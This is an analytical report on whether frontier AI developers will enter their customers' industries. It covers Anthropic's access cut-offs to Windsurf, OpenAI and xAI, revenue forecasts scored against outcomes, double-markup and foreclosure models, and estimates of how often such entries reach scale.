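Customers worry most about what the developers learn from them. An engineer who spends six months inside a bank learns how it makes decisions and where it loses money. Alex Karp, the chief executive of the data company Palantir, said customers were livid that they were paying for tokens that created no value and risking their intellectual property. Palantir sells competing services, so Karp benefits from such fears. Will Wilson, who runs the software-testing start-up Antithesis, told Semafor that companies must send their intellectual property to developers that might be trying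 to replace them, though he said he wasn't scared of Anthropic.

OpenAI and Anthropic point to their terms for business customers, which restrict how the two developers use customers' data. These terms address copying but do not stop a developer from entering a customer's industry with its own knowledge and a better model. Anthropic's terms also forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product or service. Google and OpenAI have narrower rules, aimed mainly at companies that develop competing models.

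The best reason to expect AI developers to hold back from entering their customers' industries is that they could lose those customers. In the year to September 2026, more than 1,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $1 million in revenue. If Anthropic opened a law firm, it would probably lose some of its law-firm customers to OpenAI or Google. This is a weaker reason if the new business could earn much more than the lost customers paid.

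### The three access cut-offs

The first dispute involved Windsurf, a start-up whose coding tool offered Claude. OpenAI was negotiating to buy the company in spring 2025. In early June Windsurf said that Anthropic had cut off most of its direct access to Claude with less than five days' notice. (Brookings dates the episode to April, when news of the negotiations appeared.) Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI and that Anthropic was short of computing capacity.

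Critics noted that Claude Code competed with Windsurf for the same customers. But the OpenAI deal collapsed in July, another coding company, Cognition, bought what remained of Windsurf, and Anthropic restored its access. Windsurf was still a rival of Claude Code then, so the timing supports Kaplan's explanation better than the critics'. The cutoff still harmed Windsurf, which lost a leading model while programmers were choosing between tools.

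In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Before launching GPT-5, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare it with its own models in coding, writing and safety. In January 2026 Anthropic blocked xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which had been using Claude through Cursor while developing its own models.

All three cases involved a company that trained rival models or was about to belong to one. Anthropic did not cut off Cursor, its most direct competitor in coding tools, even though xAI had accessed Claude through Cursor. The cases therefore don't show that Anthropic would cut off a law firm or a bank for competing with one of its products, though its terms would let it try.

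Anthropic's relationship with xAI also changed quickly. SpaceX, which Musk also runs, acquired xAI in February 2026. Starting that May, Anthropic signed the deals to rent computing capacity from SpaceX, so it now depends partly on the owner of a company it had blocked four months before the first deal.

### The entries and their dates

Most commitment dates are the latest possible ones. Deployment and health tools each cover two entries, one by OpenAI and one by Anthropic.

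| Entry | Role | Commitment | Launch | Scale | Break-even | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, coding tools | Tool seller | By February 2025 | February 2025 | By early 2026 | Unknown | None |
| Anthropic, financial tools | Tool seller | By July 2025 | July 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Anthropic, legal tools | Tool seller | By February 2026 | February 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | None |
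| Anthropic, design tools | Tool seller | By April 2026 | April 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Anthropic, drug development | Not yet clear | April 2026 | No drug yet | Not reached | Not reached | None |
| OpenAI, coding tools | Tool seller | By May 2025 | May 2025 | Not by early 2026 | Unknown | None |
| OpenAI, shopping | Operator | By September 2025 | September 2025 | Not reached | Unknown | Checkout withdrawn March 2026 |
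| OpenAI, video app | Operator | By September 2025 | September 2025 | Not reached | Not reached | Closure announced March 2026 |
| OpenAI, advertising | Operator | By January 2026 | February 2026 | Not reached | Unknown | None |
| OpenAI, devices | Operator | May 2025 | Not yet | Not reached | Not reached | None |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, health tools | Tool sellers | By January 2026 | January 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | None |
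| OpenAI and Anthropic, deployment | Operators | By May 2026 | 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Google, drug development | Operator | 2021 | January 2024, through partners | Not reached | Unknown | None |

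## How far the history applies to AI developers

Most of AI developers' entries into adjacent industries are less than two years old, so forecasts of them have to rely on the history of earlier firms. This only works if AI developers are similar enough to those firms. Forecasters have already used other companies' history to predict AI developers' revenue, and some of those predictions can now be compared with actual revenue.

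### The revenue forecasts

In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI found only seven US companies in the past fifty years that had grown from $10 billion to $100 billion in yearly revenue within a decade. The fastest, Tesla and Meta, took seven years, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI needs new scaling laws*. OpenAI expected $13 billion in 2025 and was reportedly forecasting $100 billion for 2028 or 2029, which would take three or four years.

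Epoch AI's reference class made the plan look more extreme than it was, because it contained only US companies. The forecasting company FutureSearch calculated that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had grown from $1 billion to $100 billion in six years, so its last tenfold increase must have taken less than six. By its count, the same growth took Microsoft 28 years, Amazon 18 and Google 14. Treating seven years as a fixed record ignores this trend toward faster growth.

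FutureSearch was still cautious about OpenAI. The May 2025 forecast in its *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026* (2025) was $39 billion in annualized revenue by mid-2027, with an 80% chance that revenue would fall between $11 billion and $70 billion. The forecasters extended OpenAI's early growth and then adjusted for the quality of rival models, as they explained in Gradient Flow's *OpenAI's $125B Claim*.

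OpenAI passed $40 billion by August 2026, almost a year early. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic together had grown from $30 billion to $105 billion since the start of the year. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several forecasts, including one from *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress. All the figures in this table are annualized:

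| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch, for OpenAI | $39 billion by mid-2027 | Over $40 billion by August 2026 |
| Superforecasters, for OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| *AI 2027*, for the largest AI company | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| Todd, for the leading developers | $225 billion by the end of 2026 | Probably too high |

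Forecasters did better on other questions. Epoch AI found that the median forecasts for AI test scores in 2025 were mostly close, although one was 20 percentage points too low. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that *AI 2027* underestimated revenue but overestimated the pace of technical progress, which ran at about 65% of the predicted speed, and later about 75%. Todd also noted that most forecasters had correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment so far.

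The forecasters therefore underestimated how fast the developers' own sales would grow, but they were right about the rest of the economy. Entering an established industry depends on both.

### Has anyone broken the record?

Nobody has broken Epoch AI's record yet, because it is for yearly revenue and the $105 billion is an annualized figure for two companies. Annualized revenue can be much higher than yearly revenue. OpenAI's annualized revenue topped $20 billion in 2025, Fortune (2026) reported, but its revenue for the year was only about $13 billion.

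The annualized revenue figures aren't fully comparable either. When a customer buys model access through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the whole payment and OpenAI counts only its share. OpenAI also includes projected customer usage in its figure, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

Anthropic had $33.2 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). If the fourth quarter matches the third, its revenue for 2026, its first year above $10 billion, will be about $50 billion. It would reach $100 billion in 2027 if quarterly revenue averaged $25 billion, 47% more than in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's revenue would have to grow by about 55% a year from its November level to reach $100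 billion in 2028. Both are plausible, so the seven-year record will probably be broken.

However, growth slowed in the autumn. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by 47% in the third quarter, after rising by 144% in the second, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's target, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026).

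Two flat months don't establish a ceiling, and growth of 47% a quarter would still multiply Anthropic's revenue more than fourfold in a year. But You and Bye suggested in August that the surge might be temporary. Coding agents became good enough for widespread use around the end of 2025, and the jump in sales that followed may not repeat. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, then only threefold in 2024.

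Fast growth in a firm's original market is also weak evidence that it will succeed in others. Google's revenue rose from about $400 million in 2002 to $6 billion in 2005, according to Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* (2026). Google then began six expansions, of which two failed and one took nine years to reach scale. Anthropic's growth likewise comes mostly from its original market. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reported that most of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from customers' use of tokens.

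### Reasons to expect faster entry

A feature of AI developers should change the forecast only if earlier dominant firms lacked it. Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares in November, and OpenAI reportedly has $130 billion on its balance sheet, but this wealth shouldn't change the forecast because AT&T, Microsoft and Google were also rich and still had failures.

A general-purpose model lets an AI developer enter several industries with the same technology. Anthropic's products for lawyers, bankers and designers all run on the same models, whereas Amazon had to build data centres for its cloud business and a separate network of vans for its parcels. Each new attempt is therefore cheap for an AI developer, which increases the number of attempts but not necessarily the chance that any one of them succeeds. A developer could succeed in more industries even with a lower success rate.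 If it tries twenty with a 30% chance in each, it will succeed in six on average, compared with 2.5 if it tries five with a 50% chance.

AI can also do part of the work of expanding. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. One explanation is that programming is only part of making a product. If coding takes 36% of the work behind a release and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, the total work falls to 0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8, or 77% of what it was, so the same staff can release 30% more. Even if coding took no time, they could release only 56% more.

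AI developers use AI more intensively than most firms, and agents are also taking over some of the testing and planning, so the 30% figure may understate their advantage. But downloads are more relevant to reaching scale, and they depend on customers' attention, which AI doesn't increase.

### Reasons to expect slower entry

AI developers' clearest disadvantage is that they have close rivals. Every firm in the reference class led its home market by a wide margin, but in April 2026 Anthropic had 32% of business use of AI models through direct access, against 25% for OpenAI and 20% for Google, according to figures that Besanson and Celani cite. Forlini reported that a new Google model was taking market share in late November, and that Amazon had just released its first open model.

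Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, add to the pressure. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 150,000 published adaptations of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. A legal-software company that competes with Anthropic can switch to another supplier or adapt an open model, whereas Netscape had no comparable way to avoid Windows.

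Computing power is scarce, so a new product competes for it with the developer's main business. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its revenue was $17 billion, or about $1.70 for each dollar of that spending. A new product that earns less per dollar of computing than selling tokens does would be worth the capacity only if the developer expected it to earn much more later.

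Developers could once get more computing power by taking a larger share of the world's supply. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of it at the end of 2025. As the leading developers' share rises, their growth will depend more on how many chips the world can make.

Licensing requirements slow firms that operate in an industry far more than firms that sell tools to it. Verizon and Alibaba faced similar barriers, so the historical record already partly reflects this effect.

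Customers' distrust is harder to measure, but it hasn't visibly reduced Anthropic's sales. Amazon's merchants had good reason to fear being copied, yet they kept selling most of the items on its site. Distrust would probably matter more if a developer started competing with customers such as law firms for their clients, because those firms can change AI suppliers more easily than merchants can replace Amazon's shoppers.

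### Why a developer might prefer to supply

A developer may never enter an industry that it could profitably supply. *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), by the economist Ronald Coase, argues that companies do some things themselves because buying them from others has its own costs, such as finding a supplier and negotiating and writing a contract. A firm also gets harder to manage as it takes on more activities, so it expands only until doing one more task itself would cost as much as arranging it through the market.

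Selling model access has low transaction costs. The developer publishes a price per token and serves thousands of customers on similar terms, while the customers deal with their own clients, complaints and local rules. Transaction costs are higher when customers need help to make the model useful, which may be why OpenAI and Anthropic set up businesses that send engineers to customers.

The usual economic argument for entering is that it removes a double markup. Suppose one developer supplies the only model that can review contracts, and one software company uses it to sell reviews. Each review costs the developer $20 in computing, and the software company's only cost is what it pays the developer. At $100 nobody buys a review, and each dollar off that price brings in one more buyer.

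| Arrangement | Price of a review | Reviews sold | Developer's profit | Software company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer charges $60 per review for access | $80 | 20 | $800 | $400 |
| Developer sells the reviews itself | $60 | 40 | $1,600 | – |
| Developer charges $20 per review plus a fixed fee of $1,200 | $60 | 40 | $1,200 | $400 |

When the companies are separate, each adds its own markup, and the higher price drives away half the buyers. When the developer enters, its profit doubles and customers pay $20 less.

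The developer can get much of this gain without entering, by selling access at cost and charging a fixed fee. It can get all of the gain if many software companies compete, because competition would force them to resell at the $60 they pay. The developer would then sell 40 reviews and earn $1,600 as a supplier. Entry is also less attractive if the developer is bad at running the service. If each review cost it $25 more than it costs a specialist, its best price would be $72.50 and its profit about $756, less than the $800 it earned from supplying.

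Xu and colleagues add a drawback of integration that the example omits. Merging a developer with a company that uses its model removes the fee between them, but it ties the company's application to that model, even if a rival's later becomes cheaper to adapt. In their calculations, integration raises profits and benefits customers when experience with one model makes it much cheaper to keep improving an application built on it. When that experience is worth little, integration can leave everyone worse off. Close competition among developers strengthens the case for staying separate, because the best model for a task may change several times a year.

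### When foreclosure pays

A developer that does enter can make life harder for rivals that depend on its model. The 2026 formal companion to the neutrality proposal by Besanson and Celani describes when this is profitable. A developer gives its own product better service than its rivals get if

α × m × S × (1 − S + s) > p × ρ × η ÷ q

The left side is what the developer gains from winning customers, where α is the share of a product's quality that depends on the model's service, m is the developer's profit margin on its own product, S is that product's market share and s is each rival's share. The right side is the revenue lost when rivals leave. It depends on the price rivals pay for access (p), the chance that a rival uses the developer's model at all (ρ), how strongly that chance responds to service quality (η), and the quality rivals receive (q).

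The paper sets α to 0.75 and m to 0.5 for OpenAI, and p to 0.15, ρ to 0.5 and η to 0.5. If q is also 0.5 and each rival has 5% of the market, the right side is 0.075. When the developer's product has 10% of the market, the left side is about 0.036, so giving rivals worse service would be unprofitable. At 40%, the left side is about 0.098, so it would be profitable. The two sides are equal when the product has 25% of the market.

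On these assumptions, foreclosure helps a developer defend a strong product more than it helps a new one reach scale, so it gives little reason to raise the estimate for new entries. It could still discourage start-ups that expect the developer to treat them well at first and badly once they depend on it, a pattern the paper also analyses.

The paper estimates the gap between a developer's own service and its rivals' at about 0.27 for Google, 0.20 for OpenAI and only 0.02 for Anthropic's consumer products, on a scale from 0 to 1. The calculation assumes a single supplier, and most of the values it uses are judgements. The paper rates the risk higher in coding, where Claude Code competes with tools that run on Claude, but it found no public evidence by April 2026 that Anthropic favoured its own tool.

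A developer could also keep its best model for its own products and chosen partners. Rivals can't remove that advantage by improving their software, and it lasts until the developer releases the model or another developer matches it. A developer can have good safety reasons for withholding a model, so outsiders may find it hard to tell caution from foreclosure.

In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), the economists Korinek and Vipra described fierce competition among the leading developers but warned that economies of scale and scope could later concentrate the market. They treated vertical integration as one of the main threats to competition. If the market does concentrate, customers will find it harder to switch, so developers will profit more from shutting out rivals in adjacent industries and will enter those industries faster.

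### The estimate

The estimate starts from the pooled record of the 24 earlier entries that launched. Of these, 58% had reached scale after three years, 63% after five and 76% after ten. The estimate uses the same starting rates for all three types of business because the samples are too small to show a reliable difference between them. The adjustments to these rates are judgements, with sizes taken from the record where possible.

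If AI developers work 1.3 times as fast on digital products, in line with the rise in software releases, they will make as much progress in three years as firms used to make in 3.9. Their three-year rate of reaching scale would then be about 63%, the pooled rate after about four years. The five-year rate would rise to 67%, and the ten-year rate would stay at 76% because no earlier entry reached scale after its tenth year.

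For regulated and physical entries, the estimate counts time from when the firm commits, because permits and construction come before sales. It allows two years for these steps, roughly how long WhatsApp waited for wider approval in India and how long Google Fiber took to launch. That leaves one year of sales in the first three years after commitment, three in the first five, and eight in the first ten.

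The press covers even small launches by AI developers, while the record for earlier firms omits projects they quietly dropped. If that record is missing one failure for every four launched entries, counting the missing failures would raise the total from 24 to 30 and lower every rate by a fifth.

To account for AI developers' close rivals and scarce computing power, the estimate uses the pooled rates minus 10 percentage points. Leaving out Microsoft, which had an exceptionally strong home position, lowers the pooled rates by 8 to 13 points.

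Four of the five earlier regulated entries launched, which gives the next one a 71% chance of launching by the method used for the pooled rates. Physical businesses have a worse record once Amazon's and Google's chips are added to the five physical entries. Only three of these seven (43%) reached outside customers within about two years of commitment. Apple's car never did, and the other three have taken nine years or more.

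Each cell gives the percentage chance of reaching scale within three, five and ten years:

| After adjusting for | Digital products, from launch | Regulated services, from commitment | Physical or upstream businesses, from commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (pooled rates) | 58, 63, 76 | 58, 63, 76 | 58, 63, 76 |
| Speed or delay | 63, 67, 76 | 46, 58, 67 | 46, 58, 67 |
| Unrecorded failures | 50, 53, 61 | 37, 47, 53 | 37, 47, 53 |
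| Rivals and computing power | 40, 43, 51 | 27, 37, 43 | 27, 37, 43 |
| Chance of launching | – | 19, 26, 31 | 11, 16, 19 |
| **Estimate, rounded** | **40, 45, 50** | **20, 25, 30** | **10, 15, 20** |

A developer that launches legal software would therefore have about a 40% chance of ranking among the top three suppliers within three years. The chance would be about 20% if it decided to practise law itself and about 10% if it decided to sell its own chips. These rates apply once a developer has launched or committed, so they do not measure how likely it is to do so.

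The three-year pooled rate has a 95% interval of 39% to 76%, so each estimate for digital products could easily be off by 20 points even if the adjustments are correct. The definition of the industry matters as much. A product may quickly rank third among AI tools for lawyers, a young market, but take many years to rank third in legal software as a whole.

The AI developers' own record is too short to correct the estimate. Five of their entries launched before the end of 2025 and have a roughly known position, and only one of these, Claude Code, had clearly reached the top three by early 2026. In the pooled record, 46% of entries reached the top three by the year after launch. At that rate, a group of five would have at most one success about 24% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence that AI developers are slower. OpenAI's coding tool may also have reached the top three since then.

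Greater speed alone would change the estimate little, because slow development was not why products such as Google+ and the Fire Phone failed. If AI made developers three times as fast, the three-year figure for digital products would rise from 40% to about 47%, and the ten-year figure would not change.

A much better product would matter more. According to You and Bye, future growth depends partly on whether each improvement in AI opens new uses, such as running large projects or automating most office work. An AI system that did a profession's work better than its members, at a fraction of the price, would have no close precedent among the twenty-six entries. If a forecaster gives such a system a 20% chance of arriving within three years and thinks 80% of digital entries would then reach scale, the three-year estimate becomes 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 80%, or 48%. At a 50% chance, it would be 60%.
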